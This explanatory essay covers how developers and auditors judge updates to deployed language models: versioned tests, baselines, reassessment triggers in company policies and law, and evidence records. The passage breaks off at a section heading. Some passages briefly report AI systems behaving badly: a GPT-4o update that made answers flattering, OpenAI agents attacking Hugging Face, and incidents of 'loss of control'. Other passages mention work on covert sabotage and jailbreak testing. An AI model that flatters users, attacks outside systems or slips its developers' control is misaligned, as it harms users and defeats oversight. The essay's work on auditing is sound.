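# Judging changes to deployed AI models: versioned tests, baselines and outside audits

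## What changes when a deployed model changes

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, keep changing those systems after the public starts using them. They retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions, adjust the filters around it and replace the software that runs it, often without renaming the product. Any of these changes can improve some answers and make others worse. To judge a change before release, the developer needs test results for both the old and new systems. So does an outside auditor, an organisation separate from the developer that tests its models or checks its safety claims. Both need to know which system produced each result, and they have to agree on what to compare the new system with.

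Whether an update seems to make a model more accurate can depend on which earlier version it is compared with. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model behind ChatGPT's free tier, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the average answer on a set of health questions shrank from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, and the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. It still made fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. The update did not change the model's name.

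### The parts of a deployed system

At the centre of an assistant is a set of weights: the numbers, many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how probable the model makes each possible next word. One fixed set of weights, released or tested under its own identifier, is a model version, or snapshot. Users reach something larger, the deployed system, which also includes:

- a system prompt, the text of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message
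- filters, separate programs that screen requests or answers and block some of them
- tools, such as web search or a program that runs code
- settings, which govern how the software picks each word and how long the model reasons before it answers
- serving software, which spreads the work over many machines.

Business customers usually connect to the model through a programming interface (API). They often request it by an alias, a model name that the provider can point to a different version without the customer changing anything.

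New weights are the most thorough change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes them. It takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. The model then writes its own answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI released five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o within about a year, all under the same name. Two versions can also share a name at the same time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users, adds new safeguards* (2026) reported that when OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, the new version of the model Sol served only the Chat part of ChatGPT, while the July versions stayed in use in two other OpenAI products, Codex and Work.

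A single line of a system prompt can also affect a model's performance. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, added a line to the system prompt of its programming assistant, Claude Code, that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no regression, meaning a behaviour that is worse after a change than before it. Engineers later removed the prompt's lines one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two different models, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. They removed the line four days after shipping it.

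Two other changes that spring altered neither the weights nor the system prompt. In March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits made the program look frozen. Users found the assistant less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change a month later. The second change was meant to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug discarded it on every later turn as well, so the model continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. None of these changes affected the API, so testing the same models through it in those weeks would not have revealed the problems.

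When a developer tightens a filter, the product refuses requests that the underlying model would have answered, and a feature that a customer was using stops working. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) lists such refusals among the effects of updates that providers make without changing the address customers use to reach the model.

Outsiders are least likely to suspect the software that serves the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces poor answers in August and September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. One sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine load-balancing change. Another gave improbable words a high probability, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in answers to English questions. Anthropic runs Claude on three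 kinds of chip and also through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, but the stray characters appeared only on its own API. Two customers could therefore have asked the same model the same question on the same day and received answers of different quality.

### From proposal to release

A proposed change, meaning any planned alteration to a deployed system, tends to start small. OpenAI tests many minor training adjustments separately, then combines them into one candidate. The combination also needs testing. After one update made GPT-4o markedly more flattering, OpenAI concluded that adjustments that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together.

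OpenAI then tests the candidate on fixed sets of questions in mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff also spend time talking with it and report anything that seems off. Safety tests come next, and a bad result on some of them can block the release. For its most capable models, OpenAI also checks whether the candidate could help with severe harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and has people inside and outside the company try to provoke dangerous behaviour. In early 2025 the blocking tests dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI measured deception and invented facts mainly to track its progress, but promised that May to let such problems block a launch too.

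If a test reveals a fault, the developer can repair the candidate and test it again. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes passages from OpenAI's system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. According to those passages, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, it saw that the new models resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's rules) less well than before, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Such repairs complicate the evidence, because results from before the repair describe a version that is not released.

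Developers usually release changes in stages. OpenAI first gives the candidate model to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage patterns with those of everyone else. Anthropic sends changes first to small "canary" groups. The developer widens the rollout if the figures look good, keeps monitoring them, and can go back to the previous version if they worsen. OpenAI rolled out the flattering GPT-4o update over two days and monitored it for two more. It then edited the system prompt as a stopgap and restored the earlier version, which took about another 24 hours.

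Smaller changes have often received less scrutiny. Anthropic committed to running a broad set of per-model tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt only after the product had problems.

### Who takes part

The developer's staff need to know which change reached which users and when, but this can be hard to track. In the spring of 2026, each of Anthropic's three changes affected a different share of Claude Code's traffic on a different schedule, and the complaints looked like a vague, general decline. In 2025, Anthropic had no clear way to connect user reports with its recent changes, and it did not at first link a jump in complaints to the load-balancing change made the same day.

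Business customers know what their own products must do, and the developer cannot test this for them. Chishti and colleagues propose that these customers write down their requirements, test each area of risk separately, and hold back any update that falls short. In their example, a company that generates database code might demand a pass rate above 95% on its functional tests, perfect formatting and no security violations. This works only if customers learn of an update in time and can stay on the old version while they test the new one. The trial behind the proposal was small, with 25 prompts that the researchers ran by hand three to five times each. It suggests that such checks are workable but does not show how often updates cause problems.

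Outside auditors bring specialist knowledge and an independent check. Most have tested finished or nearly finished models, often with only 10 to 14 days' notice before release, one evaluator told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A newer arrangement, the embedded assessment, gives them access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for this work. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the assessors' access may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints. A checkpoint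 is a copy of the weights saved during training. It may differ from the released model, so an auditor who has studied one still has to establish how the two are related.

Government institutes and academics can also evaluate models. They need much the same information as a private auditor, and a government may also want to know whether a capability has passed a threshold that concerns national security. No law required third-party evaluation when NPR reported on the matter in the autumn of 2026, though the European Union's AI Act recommends it and six American companies had promised it in a voluntary document. Public authorities may still need to reconstruct events afterwards. California sued OpenAI late that year, and the state's attorney general spoke of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". To examine a claim like that, a court would need to know which system was running during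 each incident.

### Why ordinary regression testing does not carry over

Software engineers routinely check updates by running a regression suite, a fixed and versioned set of tests, on both the old program and the new one. Each test has an expected output, and a test that used to pass and now fails points to a fault. Companies that rely on someone else's code choose when to adopt a new version.

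Language models do not fit this routine well, first of all because their outputs vary. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next words and the serving software draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer once and a bad one the next time. Chishti and colleagues saw answers to identical prompts pass every check in one run and fail in the next. They also report that a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the day after. They took this as a sign that the provider had changed something without announcing it, but with so few runs, chance explains the result about as well.

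There is also no single correct output. A question about a diagnosis has many acceptable answers, and providers publish no specification precise enough for a customer to test against. Testers therefore score answers for quality, but a score can hide a fault or be hard to interpret. Anthropic's tests missed the bugs of 2025 partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. After the October update to GPT-6 Luna, its length-adjusted score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the harder questions. OpenAI had wanted shorter answers, and how much detail to give up for them is a matter of judgement that can't be settled by comparing answers with an expected output.

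The hardest difference to manage is that one training change can affect seemingly unrelated behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. OpenAI had trained its models to support an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward signal for that style turned out to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. The 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers that used the personality contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions, probably because OpenAI reused some of the model's own outputs as training examples. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than the model before it.

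Engineers can often confine a fault in ordinary code to one module. A model's weights aren't separated in this way, so a change meant to alter one behaviour can also alter others, and a tester who checks only the intended change will miss them. OpenAI's practice reflects this to some degree. The contents list of its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on the 7 October update, includes jailbreaks, health advice, false statements and whether the models obey restrictions. Even a long list of tests would probably miss some unexpected changes, such as a model bringing up goblins.

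### Why evidence has to be dated and shared

From August 2026, the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to two versions of the model, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* labels by month. OpenAI ran the safety tests in that document at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the model that way, so a result from a higher setting would not be comparable even for the same version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) similarly used dates to compare a 3 October update with the 15 August version. Without a date or a version identifier, a reader cannot tell which system a score describes. A date alone is weaker than an identifier because only the provider can say which version was running at the time. Chishti and colleagues had to rely on the visible model name and the time of each test because they used Claude's public website, which displays no fixed version identifiers.

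Evidence that stays inside the company has a different weakness, because nobody else can find its mistakes. OpenAI published the factual error rates for the October version of Luna in a chart without giving the figures in the text, so outsiders can see that errors rose but have no exact numbers to check. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that transparency in the field was "quite poor overall".

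A developer can show test questions and records of real conversations to an auditor in confidence instead of publishing them in full. Test questions stop being useful once they enter training data, and the conversations are private; Anthropic limits even its own engineers' access to them. The auditor needs to see the tests and know which version was tested, as well as the scores, because it cannot verify the scores without that information.

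### An invented example: version A and version B

Suppose a developer runs an assistant for the general public on model version A. It plans to replace A with version B, which it has trained further to give shorter answers, and to edit the system prompt at the same time. The product will keep its name. The developer has tested both versions and believes B is ready, and it asks an outside auditor whether B is at least as safe as A.

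The auditor cannot yet say whether model B is as safe as model A. "Safe" might refer to advice given to a person in distress, help with a cyberattack or factual accuracy, and B could do better on one of these and worse on another. The developer's results for A may date from its launch, when it ran with a system prompt the developer has since rewritten. The auditor and developer also have not agreed how much worse B may do on any one test before the answer is no.

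## Deciding which changes need new evidence

An auditor comparing version B with version A will want to know whether any existing results for A can stand in for tests of B. A practical rule is to reuse an earlier result when there is good reason to think the change cannot affect what the test measured, and to rerun the test otherwise. The developer should write the reason down so that an auditor can dispute it. Repeating every test after every change would be safest, because a test result describes the whole system that produced it, but this would be slow and expensive, and most of the repeated tests would reveal nothing.

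Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* that each finding from an outside audit state its assumptions and the conditions under which it is valid, and that it lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. They think a conclusion that was accurate at the time of the audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

### A working classification

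Whether a change calls for new evidence depends largely on whether the earlier test examined the bare model (the weights without a product's system prompt, filters or tools) or the deployed system. After an edit to the system prompt, results for the bare model still hold, but any result for the product may not. The classification below is based on how the parts of a system work together and is not an established standard.

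| Change | Earlier results that may carry over | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New base model | None about the model's behaviour; a filter's accuracy on a fixed set of texts still stands | Everything, including tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Further training of the same base model | Dangerous-capability results, if the old version fell far short of the threshold and a short screening test finds no gain | All tests of behaviour: accuracy, refusals, format, alignment, resistance to jailbreaks |
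| System prompt | Results for the bare model | All tests of the product that uses the prompt |
| Settings, such as reasoning effort | Results already obtained at the new setting | Anything tested only at the old setting |
| Filters | Results obtained with the filters off | Misuse and jailbreak tests on the full system; refusals of harmless requests |
| Tools | Results for the model without tools | Dangerous-capability tests with the tool; respect for limits on its use; attacks hidden in pages or files that it opens |
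| Memory of past conversations | Results from single conversations that began with an empty memory | Tests across several sessions, especially for privacy, flattery and advice to vulnerable users |
| Context length (how much text the model can take in at once) | Results for short texts, if the same servers still handle them | Tests near the new limit, including whether the model still follows early instructions |
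| Compression of the weights | Dangerous-capability results, as a probable upper limit | Accuracy, refusals, less common languages |
| Serving software or chips | Most results, once sample answers from each type of server match the old ones | A short regression suite on every chip and cloud service; the full suite if the samples differ |

Version B combines further training with an edited system prompt, so almost nothing known about version A still applies. The developer could keep at most version A's results on dangerous capabilities, and only after a screening test.

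Even those results do not all carry over equally well. If A could help a novice carry out a cyberattack, it is prudent to assume that B can too until tests suggest otherwise. A finding that A could not help becomes doubtful once the developer adds training, tools or reasoning time that might supply what A lacked. Compression, which rounds the weights to fewer digits so that the model costs less to run, is more likely to remove a skill than to add one. But it may also weaken the model's refusals, so those need a new test. A smaller model trained to imitate a larger one should be treated as a new model, whatever its name.

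When a model is trained further, testing only the intended change is not enough. In the trial by Chishti and colleagues, database and authentication code stayed fairly stable across successive Claude models, while tasks that required output in JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs, drifted. Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra metadata, and Sonnet 4 wrote one function in JavaScript instead of Python. This fits earlier work they cite by Echterhoff and colleagues, which used the term "negative flips" for tasks that an older model handled and a newer one gets wrong even though its overall score is higher. A higher average therefore doesn't justify carrying over old results for individual tasks.

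*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes an assistant in a clinical research platform that looks up answers in a collection of documents. Someone who updates a document may alter the assistant's answers without touching the platform's code. Zhou argues that such a shift may call for a new assessment, or even a notice to the regulator. The collection should have its own version number and count as part of the tools.

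### What triggers reassessment in company policies

The large developers publish policies that commit them to reassess their models under certain conditions. These policies concern catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so an update that makes a model less accurate or more likely to flatter users will not usually trigger a reassessment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines training computation with efficiency gains, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic used calendar time because it could not measure these improvements directly. A model below both limits needed "no further testing", although the official in charge of the policy could still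 order an assessment.

The interval between full assessments was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished its evaluations three days late and that the extra time made them better. In October 2024, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The risk of rushed work is a fair argument against very frequent full assessments, though a longer interval also gives small changes more time to accumulate.

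Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect in February, dropped both numbers. Under version 3.4 (8 July), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model in public use on a date no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also analyse an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research.

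The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", and Anthropic makes the judgement itself, so outsiders can check less than they could under the 2025 rules. But the new rules are stricter in that the next Risk Report must cover a minor model that previously needed no further testing, even if Anthropic analyses it together with similar models. A model that Anthropic releases and withdraws between two reporting dates could still be missing from both reports.

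Anthropic makes a separate promise about changes to filters and other safeguards. It promises either to keep its practices consistent with its last Risk Report or to report noteworthy departures, generally in the next one. The public may therefore not learn of a loosened safeguard until months after the change.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the High level of dangerous capability, and already during development for one that reaches Critical. The April 2025 text applies to new frontier models, to significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, and to incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. OpenAI can discover an unexpected gain only by testing for it, so the rule depends on some routine test of every update. The first version, from December 2023, called for evaluations at each doubling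 of effective compute, an interval that the 2025 text omits.

That text may not last. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it had early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before public release. A newly trained version would presumably go through both reviews again, but giving a new system prompt to a model already in public use does not move it to a new stage, which is when these reviews take place.

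Google DeepMind has also moved away from fixed testing intervals. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions refer to regular evaluation instead. The third, from September 2025, provides for a further assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and leaves that judgment to Google DeepMind.

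All three companies have thus replaced numerical thresholds with judgement. The thresholds were crude because effective compute does not measure the effect of a new tool or a better prompt, and a developer could stay just below them. But an auditor could at least have asked for the calculation showing whether a model had crossed one.

### What triggers reassessment in law

Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Each signatory gives the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples of what could do this include further training, access to additional tools, more computation at the time of use,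 and material changes in how people use the model or build it into other systems. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must update the report before it releases the changed model.

The Code also requires signatories to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions for cases such as a model that has not changed. It does not define "materially" numerically, but it gives the company a clear test, which is whether the reasons in its own report still hold. An auditor who can read the report can apply the same test.

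California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The act does not define "substantially modified", but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain in a published framework how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. They must review the framework every year, but the act sets no yearly deadline for retesting an unchanged model.

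Two companies could therefore make the same change and reach different conclusions, and both could comply with the law if they followed their published criteria. An auditor can check whether a company applied its own test, but has no legal standard for judging whether the test is too lax. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with the Californian act and the EU Code.

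New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its reporting duty also covers substantially modified models, and it has the same gap in the definition.

The European Commission's guidelines suggest that a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. When the original provider keeps developing its own model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model. The legal definition of a new model therefore does not always match which versions need new tests.

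### Approving changes before they happen

Medical device regulators have faced a related problem. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has to return to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that regularly retrains its software could therefore have to submit one application after another. A law passed at the end of 2022 allows the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

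FDA guidance recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for making and testing them, which covers the data, the retraining, the test methods, the limits that results have to meet and the way users will learn of the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

For example, the plan for a hypothetical program that looks for bleeding in brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from additional types of scanner. After each retraining, the manufacturer would test the program on a set of scans kept out of training. It could release the new version under the plan only if the program still found, say, 95% of bleeds and raised no more false alarms than before. The manufacturer could not use the plan to add tumour detection, because that would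 give the program a new purpose.

Developers and auditors of general-purpose models could adopt much of this by agreement. Before any change is proposed, they could settle which kinds may go ahead without a fresh review, which tests each kind requires and how much loss is acceptable. The developer would then have less room to choose a convenient limit after seeing the scores. Chishti and colleagues propose checks by customers that also depend on limits set in advance, and they admit that they based theirs on intuition. Limits that are too strict cause false alarms, and limits that are too lenient let serious faults through.

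Three features of medical devices do not transfer so easily:

- A device has an intended use, and the FDA can judge a change against it. People use a general assistant for homework, legal questions and company, so no single purpose marks the edge of an acceptable change.
- The brain-scan program gives one kind of answer, which a specialist can check. Training that makes an assistant's answers shorter may also affect its medical advice, or its taste for goblins, so a list of permitted changes does not limit their effects.
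- Scans do not adapt to the software. People who write jailbreaks do, and a fixed test of resistance to them becomes less informative as they invent new methods.

An advance plan is also weaker without a body that can reject it. The FDA can keep a device off the market, whereas the Californian act requires developers to publish information about a model but lets them release it without a regulator's approval. A private auditor can reject a plan only if its contract gives it that power.

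The approach seems best suited to narrow changes whose effects are fairly easy to test, such as moving the same weights to another chip, compressing them, or retraining a filter on new examples of a known attack. For further training of the main model, a plan could set the tests and limits in advance but could not reasonably waive the review. Version B would need a review even if its developer had planned the shorter answers a year earlier.

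### When small updates add up

Suppose a developer promises a full assessment whenever an update scores at least 10 points more than its predecessor on a test of hacking skill. It then releases five updates, each scoring 3 points more than the one before. None triggers an assessment, yet the fifth scores 15 points more than the last fully assessed version. If the developer had compared each update with that version, the fourth would have triggered an assessment because it scored 12 points more. A developer that compares each update only with its predecessor can also miss a slow decline in quality.

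The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy dealt fairly well with small improvements that add up. It compared each model with the last one comprehensively assessed, and the six-month rule applied even if each improvement was small. Version 3.0 compared a new release with the models in the most recent Risk Report. By version 3.4, the comparison extended to any model whose relevant risks Anthropic had publicly analysed, including in a system card. A company that publishes such an analysis with each modest release thus raises the level the next release has to exceed before it needs a separate analysis.

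This matters more because analyses vary in thoroughness, and Anthropic aims to hold its Risk Reports to a higher standard than its system cards. The reports provide a backstop because one is due at least every six months.

Anthropic has also used a trigger that is harder to avoid through a series of small improvements. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Each new model is compared with Opus 4.5, however small its improvement over the previous model. People can still disagree about what counts as "clearly" exceeding it. Almost every new model will eventually exceed a fixed baseline, so the developer will then have to choose another.

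The EU Code handles a series of small changes better than SB 53, because signatories have to consider whether the justification in their report still holds after all the changes together. SB 53's phrase "an existing frontier model" could refer to last week's version or to the one in the last transparency report. A developer that used last week's version as the baseline might never have to report a gradual change.

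A developer would do better to run a broad, inexpensive set of automated tests on every update, compare the results with the last fully assessed version, and carry out a full assessment when the total change passes an agreed limit or six months have passed. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar mix for audits: periodic deep assessments, reviews after major changes or incidents, and continuous monitoring of whatever changes quickly. The developer would also need to list every update since the last full assessment, because an auditor could not otherwise tell that a series of small changes had taken place.

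### When a prompt edit matters more than retraining

The system prompt line that limited the length of Claude Code's answers used no training compute, but it lowered the score on one of Anthropic's tests. Some retraining probably changes a model's behavior less. A trigger based on effective compute would never catch a prompt edit like this one. SB 53 probably wouldn't either, since on an ordinary reading a system prompt is not part of the model. The EU Code is broader because it also covers how a company builds a model into a system, but a line about answer length would hardly undermine a justification about catastrophic risk.

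The working classification is better, but it can also mislead. Under it, an edited prompt leaves results for the bare model intact and casts doubt on all results for the product. That is correct, but the classification does not measure how large the effect will be. A company that treats "prompt edit" as another name for "minor change" will test too little. It has to measure the effect by running the same broad set of tests under the old prompt and the new one. If the difference exceeds the agreed limit, the edit should receive the same review as a retrained model. The tests need to be broad because the ones Anthropic ran for several weeks before release found nothing wrong.

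A bad prompt edit affects users until someone notices the problem, which weakens the argument that prompt edits need less review because developers can undo them quickly. People had already received worse answers by the time Anthropic removed the line. Retraining is also not always much harder to reverse, as OpenAI's quick return to the earlier GPT-4o showed.

Tests of dangerous capabilities can also be an exception to the rule that results for the bare model still hold under a new prompt. These tests depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show what it can do. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. If testers never asked a model to reason step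 by step, a system prompt that does so may bring out abilities they did not see. An old finding that a model cannot do something dangerous should therefore carry over to a new prompt only if the original testers used prompting at least as effective.

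## Tying a test result to a version, a configuration and a date

To decide whether an old finding still holds under a new prompt, an auditor has to know which prompt the original testers used. The same applies to every other part of the system that could have affected the score. Testers can keep these details in an evidence record, a file that ties a result to a model version, configuration, test version, date and tester. The record takes little effort to make while the test is running but may be impossible to reconstruct months later, because by then the developer may have edited the prompt and replaced the serving software several times.

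### What goes into the record

The record starts with the model version. The tester should request a dated snapshot, because an alias could move to new weights halfway through a test. According to the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, in which Stanford University's research centre CRFM scores OpenAI's disclosures about its o3 model, the name "o3" always leads to the latest release, whereas "gpt-4-0613" stays frozen. However, a name without a date isn't always an alias that moves. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists claude-opus-4-5 and claude-opus-4-5-20251101 as two identifiers for the same model. It is safest to record both the name requested and the identifier the API returned.

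A cryptographic hash identifies a model's weights themselves, whereas a dated name is only a label that the provider attaches. The hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different string. SHA-256, a widely used method, reduces a file of any size to 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The developer can give an auditor the hash without revealing the weights. If the released weights later produce the same hash, they are the weights that the auditor tested.

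A different hash shows only that something changed. Saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash, just as retraining does, so the parties should agree which files to hash and in what form. Someone who can reach the model only through an API cannot calculate the hash and has to trust the one the developer reports.

The auditor also needs the configuration, including the full text of the system prompt, since one added line lowered Claude Code's score in April 2026. The record should give the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, the reasoning level and the maximum answer length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. If the test uses web search, the record should include copies of the pages the model opened, because they may change before anyone reruns the test. It should also show each filter's version and whether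 the filter was on.

Outsiders cannot always find out the details of the serving software. Stanford CRFM gave OpenAI no credit on quantization (how much a company compresses the weights it serves to customers). OpenAI had disclosed nothing about it, so an auditor would have to ask the company.

Tests have versions too, so the record should identify the set of questions, the grader that marks the answers, and the harness, which is the software that gives the model its tasks and tools and collects its answers. If the grader is another language model, the record should also include that model's snapshot and instructions, because a new grader can change the score of an unchanged model. OpenAI has published some of its test code, but Stanford CRFM found that outsiders could not use it to reproduce all of the company's capability results, and that it did not seem to cover certain risk tests.

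A model's ranking can depend as much on the scoring rules as on its answers. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, compared a version of GPT-5.5 with other models on questions about dangerous pathogens. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. If SecureBio had counted refusals as wrong answers, Opus 4 would have finished far behind.

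Recording a test's start and end times, with the time zone, lets investigators check the test against the provider's log of changes and faults. They could see, for instance, whether a test of Sonnet 4 overlapped with Anthropic's 2025 routing bug.

Finally, the tester should keep the raw transcripts, meaning every prompt, answer, tool call and score, so that someone else can regrade the answers or look for faults in the test harness. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, which surveys AI companies about their safety practices, that outside testers could ask it to retain none of their data where this was technically feasible. That protects an auditor's questions, but the auditor may then hold the only copy of the transcripts.

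Here is a completed record for the invented example. The auditor has tested version B, under its new system prompt, on 400 health questions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and tester | B-health-014, completed by the outside auditor on 5 November 2026 |
| Question | How often does B give correct health information in the consumer product? |
| Model version | assistant-b-2026-10-28, both requested and returned; alias not used |
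| Weights | SHA-256 hash 9f3c…71ab (full string in the file); the developer calculated it while the auditor watched |
| System prompt | Version 42, full text attached, including the new line on short answers |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0; medium reasoning; at most 2,000 tokens per answer |
| Tools and memory | Web search and code execution off; memory empty at the start of each conversation |
| Filters | Request and answer filters on, version 7.3 |
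| Serving | Ordinary production servers; one type of chip; 8-bit weights; software build 2210 |
| Test | Health questions, version 2.1; 400 questions, three answers each; hash of the question file attached |
| Harness | Version 1.8.2; repeats a request only after a network error |
| Grader | Dated snapshot of another model, instructions version 5; two doctors checked 120 of its marks |
| Scoring rule | Refusals and missing answers count as wrong |
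| Dates | 3 November 2026, 09:10, to 4 November 2026, 16:45 (UTC) |
| Result | 1,068 of 1,200 answers correct (89.0%); 14 refusals; 2 missing |
| Transcripts | All 1,200 held by the auditor until the end of 2031; hash of the archive attached |
| Departures from the plan | A 40-minute outage on 3 November; the auditor repeated 16 requests |
| Relation to the release | Release candidate; the developer must confirm at release that the hash is the same |
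| Matching record | A-health-031: version A with its current system prompt, same test, same week |

The auditor would see every entry, while a public copy could contain hashes in place of the system prompt and the questions. The tester should write "unknown" for anything they don't know, so that nobody mistakes a blank for a default setting. Chishti and colleagues, who used Claude's public website, would have had to write "unknown" for the weights, settings, filters and serving software.

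### Why identical settings can give different answers

A second tester who copied every setting in this record would still receive different answers, as expected at a temperature of 1.0. Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all of the randomness in practice, even though it makes the model always choose the most probable token.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the American AI company Thinking Machines, tested whether Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights anyone can download, gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. The company sent it "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and collected 1,000 tokens each time. It received 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight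 as "New York City". A model chooses each token based on those before it, so one small difference can lead to others.

The cause begins with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup>, the result is 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> from itself first and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

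Thinking Machines repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one graphics chip, and the results were identical to the last digit. It found that a common explanation for results that vary between runs misses the main cause. That explanation is that the chip's many parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add their results in a different order each time.

A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Its software divides up the sums differently for large and small batches. Other customers' traffic can therefore alter the rounding in an auditor's answer, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model outputs.

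Thinking Machines rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers then came out the same. The new software was slower. On a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one.

Exact replay would let an auditor rerun a few recorded answers and treat any mismatch as a sign that the weights, settings or software had changed. But nearly all commercial services vary in the way Thinking Machines describes, and even deterministic software may give different results on another chip or after an update. If a developer turned on deterministic software only for an audit, the audit would test software that customers don't use.

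Rerunning a test may not produce the same answers, so reproducing a result usually means getting a similar score, and keeping transcripts becomes more important. How similar the scores should be is a statistical question.

### When the tested model is not the one released

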